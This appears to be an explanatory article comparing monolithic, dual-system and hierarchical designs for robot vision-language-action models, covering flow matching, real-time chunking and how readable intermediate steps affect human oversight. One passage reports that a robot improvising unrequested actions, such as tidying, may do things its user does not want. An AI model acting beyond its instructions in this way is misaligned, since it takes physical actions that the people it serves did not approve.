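# Monolithic versus hierarchical dual-system designs in robot foundation models

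## Robot foundation models and the three ways of connecting reasoning to movement

A robot foundation model is a large neural network, or sometimes a small group of networks, that learns from broad data and then controls robots across many tasks and often many kinds of body. If someone asks such a robot to clear the table after dinner, the software has to work out which plates people have finished with, what counts as a dish, and where the sink is. It also has to send the arm many motor commands each second to lift a plate without spilling the leftovers. Some designs do both jobs in one network. Others use a large, slow network for understanding and a smaller, faster one for movement, and need a way to pass information between them. The choice affects how well the robot works, what a person standing next to it can find out about its next move, and whether that person can step in.

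The understanding usually comes from a vision-language model (VLM), a network that takes images and text and produces text, such as an answer to a question about a photograph. Roboticists borrow this knowledge because robot data are scarce. The most capable VLMs learn from billions of words and pictures, and Brohan, Brown and colleagues (2023) thought robot recordings were unlikely to match that amount soon. Their own recordings came from 13 robots in an office kitchen over 17 months. Their paper, *RT-2*, introduced the name vision-language-action model (VLA) for a model, usually built on a VLM, that takes images and an instruction and produces robot actions. A VLA is one kind of policy, which is the term in robotics for any function from what a robot observes to what it does next.

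### What a policy computes

The usual notation, as Kadam and Parsa (2026), in *Vision-Language-Action Models*, give it, is

π(A_t | o_t)

and the dinner table is enough to explain all of it. Take an instruction from Shi, Ichter and colleagues (2025), in *Hi Robot*: "only take away someone's dishes if they are done eating". Let t be some moment halfway through the job. The observation o_t bundles three things that the robot has at that moment. I_t stands for the current camera images, perhaps one from the robot's base and one from each wrist. ℓ_t is the instruction. And q_t is the state of the robot's own body, such as the angle of each joint and how far the gripper is open.

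The term on the other side of the bar, A_t = [a_t, a_{t+1}, …, a_{t+H−1}], is an action chunk, a short sequence of H future actions that the network predicts in one pass. A single action a_t might be a target angle for every joint or a small displacement of the gripper. The bar means "given". The symbol π is a probability distribution over chunks, because a plate has more than one good place to grip. A network that averaged a grasp on the near rim and a grasp on the far rim would close the gripper over the middle of the plate and miss both.

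o_t covers only the present. According to Kadam and Parsa, most VLAs keep no history, partly because long histories take a lot of computation to process and partly because a network can learn to rely on cues in them that have nothing to do with the right action. If a guest has moved a bowl behind the fruit basket, such a policy has no record that the bowl exists.

### The timing problem

Large networks are slow. The biggest version of RT-2, with 55 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network), ran at only 1 to 3 hertz (times a second), and it needed a cloud service with specialised chips to do so. The 5-billion-parameter version managed about 5 hertz. OpenVLA, an open model with 7 billion parameters, reaches about 6 hertz on one high-end graphics card, according to Kadam and Parsa's table. Motors need commands at tens to hundreds of hertz. A gripper moving at half a metre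 a second covers about 17 centimetres between decisions at 3 hertz, but only 1 centimetre at 50 hertz.

Action chunks close part of the gap by separating the inference frequency (how often the network runs) from the control frequency (how often the motors receive a command). π0, a 3.3-billion-parameter model, needs 73 milliseconds to compute a chunk but still drives a robot at up to 50 hertz. However, chunks don't make the robot react any sooner. If it executes a chunk of 25 commands at 50 hertz, the last command is based on an image that is about half a second old, plus the time the network took. If a diner reaches for her plate in that half second, the gripper keeps moving according to the old image. Moving from one chunk to the next can also interrupt the motion. The robot pauses at every boundary if it waits for the next chunk, and if it computes the next chunk while moving, it can jerk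 when the new motion doesn't match the old.

These speeds give only a rough sense of scale. Papers use different measures (throughput, delay per chunk, frames per second or effective control rate) and different hardware, and Kadam and Parsa warn against ranking the figures.

The other remedy is to run two networks at different speeds. *Efficient Vision-Language-Action Models for Embodied Manipulation* (Guan, Hu and colleagues, 2025), a survey of ways to make VLAs run faster and with less computation, treats this mainly as an efficiency technique. Most of the delay in a VLA comes from its language model, so this large model runs only occasionally. A lightweight motor network uses each of the large model's updates for several steps, with new camera images at each step. The motor network can respond to the diner's hand at once, but its guidance about the task is as old as the large model's last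 update.

### From planners over fixed skills to split networks

Splitting reasoning from movement predates the VLA. *Do As I Can, Not As I Say* (2022) described SayCan, in which a language model rated how useful each skill on a fixed list would be for the instruction, while a learned value function estimated the chance that the skill would succeed in the robot's current situation. A sponge is useful for a spill, but "pick up the sponge" should score badly if no sponge is in reach. PaLM-E (2023) fed sensor readings directly into a 562-billion-parameter language model, which still served as a planner above other controllers. Brohan and colleagues objected that such planners do little more than parse a command into primitives, and that the controllers underneath don't benefit from what the large model learned on the web. They therefore did everything in one network, RT-2. They divided each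 dimension of the gripper's movement into 256 steps and trained a VLM to output the step numbers as if they were words. RT-2 worked well but ran slowly. From late 2024, researchers returned to splitting the work, now with learned networks for both parts. In 2025, NVIDIA's GR00T N1 joined a VLM to a fast motor network through learned features, and Hi Robot joined two VLMs, one of them fine-tuned for movement, through plain text. Many of these systems carry labels from psychology. Shi and colleagues take "System 1" (automatic) and "System 2" (deliberate) from Daniel Kahneman's account of human thinking and apply them to the motor policy and the reasoner, respectively. The labels don't specify how the two halves communicate, since Shi and colleagues use them for models linked by sentences and Guan and colleagues use them for models linked by vectors. The older arrangement is also still in use.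 Kadam and Parsa mention two Gemini 4 models, from October and November 2026, that control robot arms by writing and running code, though Google has published no details of the method.

### Three patterns and one equation

Kadam and Parsa sort the field into three patterns. In a monolithic design, a single network maps the observation to actions, as RT-2 does. In a dual-system design, a slow VLM, the reasoner, is connected to a fast motor policy through latent features, which are learned numbers with no assigned meaning, and the two are trained together. In a hierarchical design, the reasoner produces something people can read, and a separately trained motor policy carries it out.

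For the hierarchy they give a factorisation, which splits the policy in two:

π(A_t | o_{0:t}) = π_low(A_t | I_t, q_t, z_t) π_high(z_t | I_{0:t}, ℓ_t)

In the table example, the reasoner π_high takes the instruction ℓ_t, with its rule about people who are still eating, and I_{0:t}, all the images since the start of the job. It produces the intermediate z_t. In Hi Robot, z_t is a subtask, a short instruction such as "pick up the plate" that covers a few seconds of movement at most. In other systems, it can be a path drawn on the camera image, a picture of the goal, or a command like "turn left 30 degrees". The motor policy π_low then takes the current images, the joint angles q_t and z_t, and produces the chunk A_t. Hi Robot recomputes z_t once a second, or immediately when the user says something, and the motor policy produces chunks more often.

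The motor policy π_low does not take the instruction ℓ_t as an input, so it never receives the rule about unfinished dinners. If the reasoner outputs "pick up the plate" while a guest is still chewing, the motor policy has no instruction to hold back. The same omission makes the arrangement attractive for supervision, because everything the reasoner contributes to the movement has to pass through z_t, and a person can read z_t if it is a sentence.

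π_low also receives no information about the past. *MemER* (Sridhar, Pan and colleagues, 2025) gives that information to the reasoner, which receives the most recent camera frames plus up to about eight saved keyframes from earlier in the job. The reasoner can therefore send the robot straight to a bin it searched some minutes before. The motor policy receives only the subtask and the current view. The reasoner runs at about 1 hertz and the motor policy at about 2 hertz, counted in action chunks. That difference in speed is too small to justify two networks. MemER's split provides memory, so timing alone does not explain why people choose hierarchies.

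The equation is slightly loose. Its right-hand side is the joint probability of a particular z_t and a particular A_t, so recovering the left-hand side would require summing over every possible z_t. *π0.5* (Black, Brown and colleagues, 2025) correctly writes the left-hand side as a joint distribution over the text and the actions. The joint form matches how the robot works, since it produces one subtask and acts on it instead of blending all the subtasks it might have chosen. This is why there is a single sentence to inspect.

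The factorisation sets the order of computation and what each step has access to, but not the number of networks, their weights, their training or the hardware they run on. Given "put away the dishes", π0.5 first predicts "pick up the plate" and then predicts the actions with the same model. Sridhar and colleagues say that the high-level policy may be a separate VLM or may share its weights with the low-level policy.

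### Where the labels break down

Researchers disagree about how to classify dual systems. In *Large VLM-based Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotic Manipulation*, a survey first published in August 2025, Shao, Li and colleagues use only two classes, monolithic and hierarchical, and count dual systems as monolithic. They call a model hierarchical only if it produces an intermediate output that people can interpret and its planner and policy are optimised independently. Kadam and Parsa (November 2026) start from this scheme but put dual systems in a separate class.

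The two surveys also differ in how they classify individual models. π0 contains a VLM and an "action expert", a separate set of weights that produces the movements. Shao and colleagues classify it as a dual system. Kadam and Parsa classify it as monolithic because the action expert belongs to the same transformer (the standard architecture of language models) as the VLM and uses the VLM's internal features at every layer. They define a dual system as one in which one network passes a single latent to another.

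Its successor π0.5 has received all three labels. Black and colleagues call its design "a simple hierarchical architecture", Shao and colleagues list it as a dual system, and Kadam and Parsa classify it as monolithic with an internal hierarchy. Other authors divide the field differently. Guan and colleagues count Fast-in-Slow as a dual system, although it is a single network. Sridhar and colleagues put every model with a high-level policy into one class, whether that policy outputs a sentence, a set of waypoints or an embedding (another name for a latent vector).

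Everyone agrees on how π0.5 works, but each author emphasizes a different property when classifying it: separate weights, the width of the connection, or the order of the steps. These labels can mislead when people use them to infer a model's other properties. Shao and colleagues write that monolithic models reason in latent spaces that are often opaque to outsiders, while hierarchical models produce plans that people can check or change. This is true of their hierarchical class by definition, but π0.5, which they class as monolithic, writes its next subtask in plain English before it moves. They also say that dual systems differ from hierarchies in having no interpretable intermediate output, yet a few paragraphs later they credit one family of dual systems with "strong interpretability".

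### Two questions in place of the labels

For any system, it is more useful to ask what passes across the interface from the reasoner to the motor policy, and whether the parts were trained together.

An interface is readable if it consists of text, a drawn path or an image that a person or another program can check. Otherwise it consists of learned features, which a person would see only as a list of numbers. The parts count as trained together if errors in the predicted movements also adjusted the reasoner's weights. Joint training lets the features take whatever form helps the movement, even if no person or other program could use it. Parts trained separately need a shared vocabulary. In Hi Robot, both models learn from the same set of labelled clips, mostly one to three seconds long, with labels such as "pick up one piece of lettuce". This shared vocabulary lets Shi and colleagues describe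 their framework as modular, since another motor policy that follows language could replace the one they used.

The answers vary independently, which gives four combinations.

| What crosses the interface | Parts trained together | Parts trained separately |
|---|---|---|
| Learned features | GR00T N1 | GR00T N1.5 |
| Text, a path or an image | π0.5 | Hi Robot |

The usual labels obscure the designs in the top right and bottom left cells. GR00T N1.5 keeps its VLM frozen during both pretraining and fine-tuning, so robot data never change it, but the VLM's output is no more human-readable than that of its jointly trained predecessor. π0.5 is a single jointly trained model, but it has a human-readable intermediate step.

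The options in the training column fall along a scale. GR00T N1.6 unfreezes only the top four layers of its VLM. Knowledge insulation trains both parts at the same time but blocks corrections from the action expert to the VLM, which meanwhile learns from a tokenised version of the same actions. Readability also has intermediate cases. For example, a person can learn from a path drawn over a camera image where the gripper should go, but much less about why.

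On this grid, the dispute over whether π0 is one network or two doesn't matter for a supervisor. Its VLM passes learned features to its action expert, and its developers trained the two together, so it belongs in the top left cell beside GR00T N1. RT-2 in its basic form has no cell because it has no interface. Its network converts the image and instruction directly into numerical commands for the arm.

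## Single networks, with and without written intermediate steps

In its basic form, RT-2 produces a movement the way a chatbot produces a sentence. Suppose one guest has left the dinner table and someone tells the robot to take that guest's plate to the sink. The network divides the camera image into patches and converts every patch and every word of the instruction into a token, the unit that a language model takes in and puts out. All the tokens pass through the same stack of layers. Where a chatbot would then output the next word, RT-2 outputs one of its 256 step numbers for the first dimension of the gripper's movement, then one for the next, until the action is complete.

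The VLM needs no new parts for this, so RT-2 could learn from web data and robot recordings together. OpenVLA kept the scheme and learned from 970,000 robot episodes. However, the network has to run once for every number, so a chunk of 50 actions with seven dimensions each takes 350 runs. The steps are also coarse, about 2 millimetres apart if a dimension spans half a metre. Kadam and Parsa conclude that such schemes decode slowly and struggle with fast, dexterous movement.

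Two later methods increased the speed in different ways. FAST compresses a chunk with the discrete cosine transform, also used in JPEG images, before turning it into tokens, so a smooth movement needs only a few tokens. OpenVLA-OFT drops the tokens and predicts a whole chunk of decimal numbers in one pass, which raised OpenVLA's throughput 26-fold. But its training minimizes the absolute error between its prediction and the demonstration, so it gives one answer per observation, which may again lie between a grasp on the near rim of a plate and one on the far rim.

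### How π0 turns noise into a movement

*π0* (Black, Brown and colleagues, 2024) describes a network that keeps both grasps as options and still produces a whole chunk at once. The network, built at the company Physical Intelligence, starts from a chunk of random numbers and shifts them in ten small steps until they form a movement. This technique, called flow matching, is closely related to the diffusion methods used in image generators.

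For training, take a recorded chunk A_t of 50 actions in which a person lifts a plate by remote control. The training program draws random noise ε of the same size, picks a number τ between 0 and 1, and mixes the two:

A_t^τ = τA_t + (1 − τ)ε

At τ = 0 the mixture is pure noise, and at τ = 1 it is the recorded movement. The network receives the mixture, the value of τ and the observation o_t, and has to output the direction that leads from the noise to the recording. The loss is the squared error of that direction, averaged over recordings and noise:

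L(θ) = E ‖ v_θ(A_t^τ, o_t) − (A_t − ε) ‖²

Here v_θ is the network's output and θ stands for its weights. To produce a movement, the robot's computer draws fresh noise and repeatedly takes a small step in the direction that the network gives:

A_t^{τ+δ} = A_t^τ + δ v_θ(A_t^τ, o_t), with δ = 0.1

The paper prints the training target with the opposite sign, as ε − A_t, which doesn't fit its own sampling rule. For example, if the noise for one joint angle is 2 and the recorded angle is 10, the direction is 8, and ten steps of 0.8 lead from 2 to 10. With the printed sign, the same ten steps would lead to −6.

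Squared error favours averages here too, but this method handles the two rims better because the network averages directions, and does so separately for every noisy starting point. Suppose the near rim is at −1 and the far rim at +1, demonstrators use both equally often, and the network has learned the directions perfectly. If the noise starts at 0.3, the value first drifts towards the middle and reaches 0.21 after four steps, because at high noise levels it could still belong to either grasp. From then on the far rim is more likely, so the average direction tilts towards it, and the tenth step ends at +1. A start at −0.3 ends at −1 in the same way. The random starting value therefore determines the grasp, and only a start extremely close to zero would leave the gripper between the two rims.

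During training, Black and colleagues sample τ mostly from the noisy end of its range. They reason that a camera image and joint angles narrow down the right movement far more than a caption narrows down a picture. They therefore consider the early steps the hard part, when the network has to find the average movement from the observation alone.

### How the action expert uses the VLM

The network that predicts these directions is one transformer with two sets of weights. Image patches and words go through the 3 billion weights of PaliGemma, an open VLM. Joint angles and noisy actions go through the second set, called the action expert, which has 300 million weights and starts out untrained. The two groups of tokens interact only in the attention layers.

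In attention, every token has a query, a key and a value, each a list of numbers. The network compares a token's query with the keys of other tokens and adds up their values, with the best matches counting most. In π0, the expert's weights produce the query for an action token, such as the action 0.2 seconds into the reach for the plate. The keys and values used with that query include those the VLM's weights produced for the patches and words. The action token can therefore use information from the patches that show the plate's rim and from the word "plate".

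This happens at all 18 layers, so the expert can use the VLM's intermediate results as well as its final ones. At each layer, every patch or word has a key and a value of 256 numbers each, for a total of 9,216 numbers per patch or word across the 18 layers.

At run time, the joint angles and actions can attend to the image and word tokens, but not the reverse. This keeps unfamiliar inputs away from the VLM. It also saves time, because the VLM's keys and values don't change while the noise turns into a movement, and the computer can calculate them once and reuse them in all ten steps. Of the 73 milliseconds that a chunk takes on a consumer graphics card, 14 go to encoding three camera images, 32 to passing the observation through the network and only 27 to the ten steps together. Repeating the observation pass at every step would add almost 0.3 seconds.

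### One chunk boundary, with numbers

A single network like this still has to get from one action chunk to the next. Suppose the old chunk carries the plate past a wine glass on the left, and the new chunk, based on a later image, passes it on the right. Either path works, but a robot that switches midway jerks sideways, and one that averages the two hits the glass. Averaging overlapping chunks hurt performance in early tests of π0.

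Black, Galliker and Levine (2025), in *Real-Time Execution of Action Chunking Flow Policies*, solve this problem without adding a second network or retraining the first. Their method, real-time chunking, computes the next chunk while the robot executes the current one. Part of the next chunk is fixed, and the network fills in the rest to match it.

Their robot runs π0.5 with chunks of H = 50 actions, one every 20 milliseconds. Computing a chunk takes 97 milliseconds and the local network adds 10 to 20, so the robot has to cover a delay of about d = 6 actions. Suppose also that a new computation starts every s = 25 actions. (The value of s is only for illustration; it is the one that their stop-and-wait baseline used.)

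The old chunk has positions 0 to 49. After position 24, half a second in, the cameras deliver a new image and the computation starts. The robot can't wait, so it executes positions 25 to 30 of the old chunk in the meantime. The new chunk counts from the moment of the new image, and its positions 0 to 5 refer to the same six moments. By the time it is ready, they will have passed. The algorithm freezes them at the old values. The old chunk also has a plan for positions 31 to 49, but the robot hasn't executed any of it yet, so the new chunk may depart from it, and more freely the further ahead it looks. Each old action gets a weight W_i, where i is the position in the new chunk:

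W_i = 1 for i < d

W_i = c_i (e^{c_i} − 1)/(e − 1) for d ≤ i < H − s, where c_i = (H − s − i)/(H − s − d + 1)

W_i = 0 for i ≥ H − s

With these numbers, the weights come out as follows.

| Position in the new chunk | Same moment in the old chunk | Weight of the old action |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 5 | 25 to 30 | 1 |
| 6 | 31 | 0.88 |
| 10 | 35 | 0.49 |
| 15 | 40 | 0.19 |
| 20 | 45 | 0.04 |
| 25 to 49 | none | 0 |

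The algorithm applies the weights while it turns the noise into a movement. At each step, it extrapolates to the finished chunk, compares it with the old chunk and multiplies the differences by the weights. It then works backwards through the network to find the change in the noisy numbers that would shrink those differences, and adds this change to the step. If the old chunk took the robot past the glass on the left, the new one also starts on the left. The robot switches to the new chunk at position 6, about 0.12 seconds after the image. The correction takes 21 milliseconds per chunk.

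Real-time chunking removes the pause and reduces the jerk, but the robot can still be slow to react. If a guest reaches for the plate just after the cameras deliver an image, the next image comes 25 actions later and takes another six actions to affect the movement, a total of 0.62 seconds. Starting a new computation every six actions, the shortest interval the six-action delay allows, would cut the total to 0.24 seconds. In simulation, real-time chunking always did better with more frequent updates.

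The method also limits how slow the network can be, because it requires d ≤ s ≤ H − d. The delay therefore can't exceed half a chunk, which here is half a second. The largest RT-2, which runs at 1 to 3 hertz, would be close to that limit at best.

Black, Galliker and Levine tested real-time chunking on six two-armed tasks, such as lighting a candle with a match and plugging in an Ethernet cable, over 480 episodes and 28 hours of robot time. They added delays of 100 and 200 milliseconds to imitate a larger model or a distant server. As the delay grew, throughput (the share of the task completed per unit of time) didn't fall with real-time chunking, but it fell steadily when the robot stopped and waited for each chunk. With averaging, the added delays made the arms oscillate so badly that they triggered the safety stop. Without added delay, the advantage of real-time chunking over stopping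 and waiting was not statistically significant. Real-time chunking saved time by skipping the pauses, but the robot also needed fewer movement steps to get equally far, which suggests that it made fewer mistakes. The method had a large advantage in the final score on lighting the match, the one task that allowed no second attempt.

A company ran these tests on its own method, with ten trials per task and setting. Later papers keep the approach but try to remove its overhead. *Real-Time Robot Execution with Masked Action Chunking* (2026) argues that the correction adds delay, and moves the adjustment into training so that it adds no overhead at run time. *Action-Prior Denoising for Smooth Real-Time Chunking* (2026) compares run-time and training-time adjustments, including a version that fine-tunes the model for one pass through the data with simulated delays.

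The result weakens the argument that robots need two networks for speed, because a single network of about 3 billion parameters can control a robot smoothly at 50 hertz without a second, faster network. Black, Galliker and Levine call the split into System 1 and System 2 "orthogonal" to their method, since a split system could use it too.

### Knowledge insulation

π0 has a weakness that has nothing to do with timing. Its action expert starts with random weights, so early in training its directions are mostly wrong. The training algorithm corrects every weight that contributed to an error, and the VLM's weights contributed through all those keys and values. The VLM therefore receives a stream of corrections that stem from the expert's inexperience, and these can overwrite what it learned from the web.

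The damage shows in how well the robot follows instructions. *Knowledge Insulating Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) found that π0 struggled to follow instructions in a table-clearing test. π0-FAST, which produces compressed action tokens and has no separate expert, followed them well but took twice as long to clear the table because producing tokens one by one is slow. The paper hypothesizes that a model which keeps more of its VLM's knowledge is more likely to use its language input.

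Knowledge insulation combines the strengths of the two. The expert still uses the VLM's keys and values, but training treats them as constants, so the expert's gradients don't reach the VLM. The VLM learns from compressed action tokens instead and can still answer questions about web images. At run time, the robot skips the tokens and uses the expert. The model follows language well and trains as quickly as π0-FAST.

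Another variant in the paper also followed language better than π0. It used the VLM's own weights to produce continuous actions, which left only small input and output layers to learn from scratch. So the problem does seem to come from attaching a large untrained part to a trained one, rather than from putting language and movement in one network.

### The case for one network

People who favour one network mostly argue that splitting it loses information. If a reasoner sends a motor policy the instruction "pick up the plate", the sentence leaves out the knife balanced on the rim, and the motor policy has to detect it again. π0's expert has thousands of numbers about every image patch that shows the knife. The robotics company Generalist makes a related point in *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners* (August 2026), which says that showing someone exactly how to seat two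 Lego bricks is far easier than describing it. GEN-1.5 therefore accepts demonstrations as prompts. A person records a task for 3 to 12 seconds with a pair of handheld grippers, the recording goes into the model's 30-second memory, and the robot attempts the task immediately. Across ten short tasks, such as opening a jar, this worked 59% of the time.

All this is a stronger argument against using words as an interface than against using a learned vector, which could in principle encode the knife's position, but only as well as its size and training allow.

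A second objection to splitting is that the motor network may be too small. Black, Galliker and Levine point out that a split design puts most of its parameters in the slow model, keeps the fast one small and needs its own training procedure. Generalist's *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction* (November 2025) suggests that a small motor network could be a handicap. As the company trained models on more recordings of physical work, its 1-billion-parameter model stopped improving early, while models with 6 and 7 billion kept improving. Generalist connects this with Moravec's paradox, the observation that perception and dexterity, which people find effortless, take more computation than abstract reasoning. If so, dual systems put their large network on the easier half of the job. But the experiment measured how well each model predicted the next action in one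 unseen task, and it didn't include a split system. A small motor network that receives features from a large VLM, such as π0's 300-million-parameter expert, may not run into the same limit as a small model on its own.

The remaining argument is that one network can have one training objective. In a hierarchy, the planner learns from labelled subtasks, and if those subtasks are awkward for the arm, the arm's errors never correct the planner. In one jointly trained network, an error in the movement can adjust any weight that contributed to it. A single objective also gives developers one number to track. Generalist found that the prediction error on a task, after fine-tuning, follows a power law in the amount of pretraining data:

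L(D) = (D_c/D)^α

D is the number of recorded trajectories, and the company fits the constants D_c and α for each task. It uses the formula to estimate how much data a customer's task will need.

Knowledge insulation seems to contradict this argument, because blocking the movement errors from reaching the VLM made the robot better at following instructions. But Physical Intelligence starts with a VLM whose knowledge it wants to keep, while Generalist has much less such knowledge to protect. Generalist (2026) reports that it trained about 99% of the parameters of GEN-1, the model between GEN-0 and GEN-1.5, from scratch, and calls vision-language training a "crutch" for a time when robot data were scarce. Generalist had more than half a million hours of recordings by the time of GEN-1, compared with about 10,000 for π0. The benefit of a single objective may therefore depend on having enough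 data to do without a pretrained VLM, and few developers have that much.

It is hard to tell from outside how far Generalist's models are single networks. The company describes "Harmonic Reasoning", a core feature of GEN-0, as training the model to think and act at the same time, and an evolved version helps GEN-1 work faster. Generalist doesn't explain the mechanism in its announcements. It describes GEN-1 and GEN-1.5 as large multimodal models that produce actions directly, at 100 hertz in the case of GEN-1.5, which sounds like one network. But it also writes that GEN-1 is more accurately called a "system" than a "model", because much of its performance comes from components around the weights. The company compares GEN-1 mainly with its own earlier models and with single-network models such as π0, so GEN-1's success rates don't show whether a split design would have done worse.

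### Networks that write before they act

A single network can also produce words or a drawn path before it produces the movement. It already contains a language model, and whatever it writes becomes part of the input for its next output.

Embodied chain-of-thought, which adds the most text, trains a VLA to write out a plan, the current subtask, the required motion, bounding boxes (rectangles around the relevant objects) and the gripper's position before it produces an action. Kadam and Parsa report that this raised OpenVLA's success rate by 28 percentage points with no additional robot data. The boxes might be the most useful part for a bystander at the dinner table, because "Pick up the plate" doesn't specify which plate, and a box around the plate of a guest who is still eating is easy to spot. Since the actions come after the text, a program could in principle pause the model before it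 acts, change a line and let it continue from there.

π0.5 writes much less, only the next subtask, and its action expert then produces the chunk. A person can take over the writing, because the subtask is an ordinary short instruction. The π0 team did this with the model's predecessor. People gave π0 intermediate commands while it worked, about 30 of them to clear 12 objects from a table. π0 could respond to commands at that level because its training data included labels for segments of about two seconds.

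*Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025) describes a "thinking" VLA from Google DeepMind that writes a trace in plain language before it outputs an action. The trace names the next step, such as picking up a yellow tennis ball with the left hand, and, at a finer level, describes the motion, as in "left arm moves forward". The model writes new traces as it works, so a change of step, such as from picking up the ball to putting it in a white bag, also shows when the model treats the earlier step as finished. The developers say this helps because turning "sort the clothes" into joint movements in one go is hard to learn, while the VLM inside the network is already good at turning it into smaller instructions. They report a sizable gain on tasks with several steps.

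The developers say that people can read the trace to predict what the robot will do next. They don't describe editing the trace as a way to correct the robot, although a person can always change the model's initial instruction. When a planner sits above the VLA, as in DeepMind's full system, that instruction is also readable text. For a request to pack a suitcase for London, the planner might send "pack the rain jacket into the luggage", which the VLA breaks down into picking up the jacket and closing the gripper.

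MolmoAct first produces depth tokens, which encode how far away things are, then a line along which the gripper should move, and finally the actions. A person can edit the line before the model generates actions from it. With three plates on the table, moving the end of the line is quicker and more exact than describing the right plate. But the line can't express a rule such as "only if they are done eating". Kadam and Parsa discuss MolmoAct among the hierarchical models because its intermediate step is explicit, which again confuses whether people can read the intermediate step with how many networks the model has.

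| Design | What it writes | When | Can a person edit it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embodied chain-of-thought | Plan, subtask, motion, object boxes, gripper position | Before an action | In principle, by changing the text before the action |
| π0.5 | One subtask | Before the action chunks | Yes, a typed instruction can take its place |
| Gemini Robotics 1.5, thinking on | Next step and motion description | Before acting, renewed during the task | Developers describe inspection; the instruction can be changed |
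| MolmoAct | Depth tokens and a path | Before the actions | Yes, the path |

Writing intermediate steps takes time because the model generates text one token at a time. If a token took 20 milliseconds, a 30-token motion description would take 0.6 seconds, longer than the half second of movement that π0 executes from one action chunk. This favours short texts, or generating text less often than actions. VLingNav, a navigation model, writes out its reasoning only when needed.

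### What an observer sees

An outside observer of RT-2 or OpenVLA can read the numbers for the next action but not its purpose. π0 gives a longer preview, because each chunk covers one second of movement at 50 hertz. The numbers refer to the robot's own joints, so software can convert them into a path through the room and check whether the arm would enter a forbidden area, though a person would not have time to do this by eye. In the worked example of real-time chunking, the robot executes positions 6 to 30 of each chunk and replaces the rest, so a check on the whole second would include some movements that never happen. The path also doesn't show the reason for a movement, since the arm would approach an occupied plate in the same way whether the network had failed to detect the guest or had inferred that she was finished.

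An observer can see what someone asked GEN-1.5 to do by watching the input demonstration in its memory, but can't tell from it whether the robot will do something different. Generalist gave the model five minutes of demonstrations of sweeping a block into a bowl with a brush. When the brush was replaced with a dustpan, the robot lifted the block and tipped it into the bowl, which nobody had shown it. Generalist considers such improvisation a strength, but concedes in its GEN-1 announcement that it can also be a liability, because a robot that spontaneously tidies up misplaced items is taking physical actions that its user may not want.

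Models that write intermediate steps give advance notice of the robot's actions, over different time spans. π0.5's subtask covers the next few seconds, a thinking trace covers the next step and the next motion, and an embodied chain-of-thought includes a plan for the task. They differ less in how much they show about the reasons for an action. Both the subtask "pick up the plate" and a trace that describes the left arm moving forward leave out the judgement about whether the guest has finished. An observer would learn about that judgement only if the model had been trained to write it down.

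In all of these designs, camera input can also reach the motors without passing through the text. A π0-style action expert attends to the image patches directly, regardless of the subtask text, and Google DeepMind can run the same model with its thinking mode off, so that it controls the robot without writing a trace. Experiments are therefore needed to determine whether the movement follows the text when the model does write it.

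## Fast and slow networks joined by a learned vector

π0's action expert can't start a chunk from a new camera image until the VLM has processed that image, because it needs the VLM's keys and values at every layer. Helix, a model that controls humanoid robots, avoids this dependency. Its large network and its small one run on separate chips, each at its own speed, and a single list of numbers passes from one to the other. The robot maker Figure announced the model in 2025, and Figure's *Helix* gives enough detail to follow a movement from start to finish.

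### One movement through Helix

In Helix, the reasoner, which Figure calls System 2, is an openly available VLM with 7 billion parameters. It condenses a camera image, the positions of the robot's wrists and fingers, and an instruction such as "pick up the empty plate" into one latent vector. It stores the vector in memory that both networks can access, and repeats the process with the latest image 7 to 9 times a second.

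The motor policy, System 1, has 80 million parameters, about a ninetieth as many as the slow network. It receives the same kinds of images and body data, but more often, and processes the images with its own vision layers, which Figure pretrained in simulation. At every step, it reads the current vector from shared memory, converts it to the format of its image features and appends it to them. It then outputs targets 200 times a second for 35 degrees of freedom (independently controlled movements) in the fingers, wrists, torso and head.

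Each vector therefore has to last for about 22 commands (200/9) to 29 commands (200/7), or 0.11 to 0.14 seconds. If the VLM runs its passes back to back, the image used to compute a vector is already 0.11 to 0.14 seconds old when the vector arrives, because the computation takes that long. The image is twice as old just before the next vector replaces it.

A diner who reaches for her plate probably hasn't finished eating. Figure assigns this kind of inference to System 2. Until System 2 sends a new vector, the arm may avoid her hand but still reach for the plate.

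### How training gives the vector its content

Nobody tells the VLM what the numbers should mean. Figure recorded about 500 hours of people operating robots by remote control, and had another VLM look at each clip and supply the instruction that would have led to it. It then trained both networks of Helix together to reproduce the recorded movements. Figure publishes no formula, but its description corresponds to

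z = f_φ(o_{t−Δ}, ℓ)

â_t = g_θ(o_t, z)

L = ‖â_t − a_t‖²

Here f_φ is the VLM with weights φ, g_θ is the motor policy with weights θ, z is the vector, â_t is the predicted action and a_t is the recorded one. (Figure mentions only a "standard regression loss", and squared error is the usual choice.) The correction to the VLM follows from the chain rule:

∂L/∂φ = (∂L/∂â_t) (∂â_t/∂z) (∂z/∂φ)

The first factor measures how the error changes with the predicted action, the second how the action changes with each number in the vector z, and the third how those numbers change with the VLM's weights. The VLM learns from the robot's movements only through z. If the predicted fingers close too early on the plate's rim, the product of all three factors shows how to adjust the VLM so that its next vector leads to better timing.

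Through training on many recordings, the two networks learn an arbitrary code that only they use. An engineer could multiply every vector by a fixed rotation, which mixes all its numbers, and build the reverse rotation into the layer where System 1 receives the vector. If that layer is linear, every number in the shared memory would change, but the robot would move exactly as before. There is therefore no reason to expect the twelfth number, for example, to stand for "plate".

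The symbol Δ in the first equation is a delay that Figure adds during training. The VLM gets an older image than System 1, with the gap set to match the delay on the real robot. Without this gap, both networks would train on images from the same moment, and System 1 could learn to rely on the vector for the exact position of the plate. On the robot, that position would be out of date, since a hand moving at half a metre a second travels 6 to 7 centimetres during one VLM pass. With the gap, relying on the vector for exact positions causes errors during training, so System 1 learns to take them from its own images. Real-time chunking also handles a known delay, but it holds the next few actions fixed at run time instead of training the model on old inputs.

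As described for OpenVLA-OFT, the regression loss has the drawback of rewarding an average when two grasps are equally good. The vector can't determine which rim to grasp, because the VLM computes it from much the same information.

Figure reports that Helix picked up thousands of objects it had never seen in training, but gives no success rate. Figure also didn't compare Helix with a single network trained on the same data, so the announcement can't show how much the two-network design contributed.

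### Helix 02 and the learned balance controller

The first Helix controlled only the upper body. In January 2026, Figure's *Introducing Helix 02* presented a version that also walks. System 1 now receives data from palm cameras and fingertip touch sensors, and sets targets for every joint, including the legs. Below it, Figure added System 0, a 10-million-parameter network that takes in joint states and body motion and sends commands to the motors 1,000 times a second. System 0 keeps the robot upright while carrying out System 1's targets, and sends five motor commands for each target. If System 2 still runs at its old speed, each vector it sends to System 1 now leads to between 111 and 143 motor commands.

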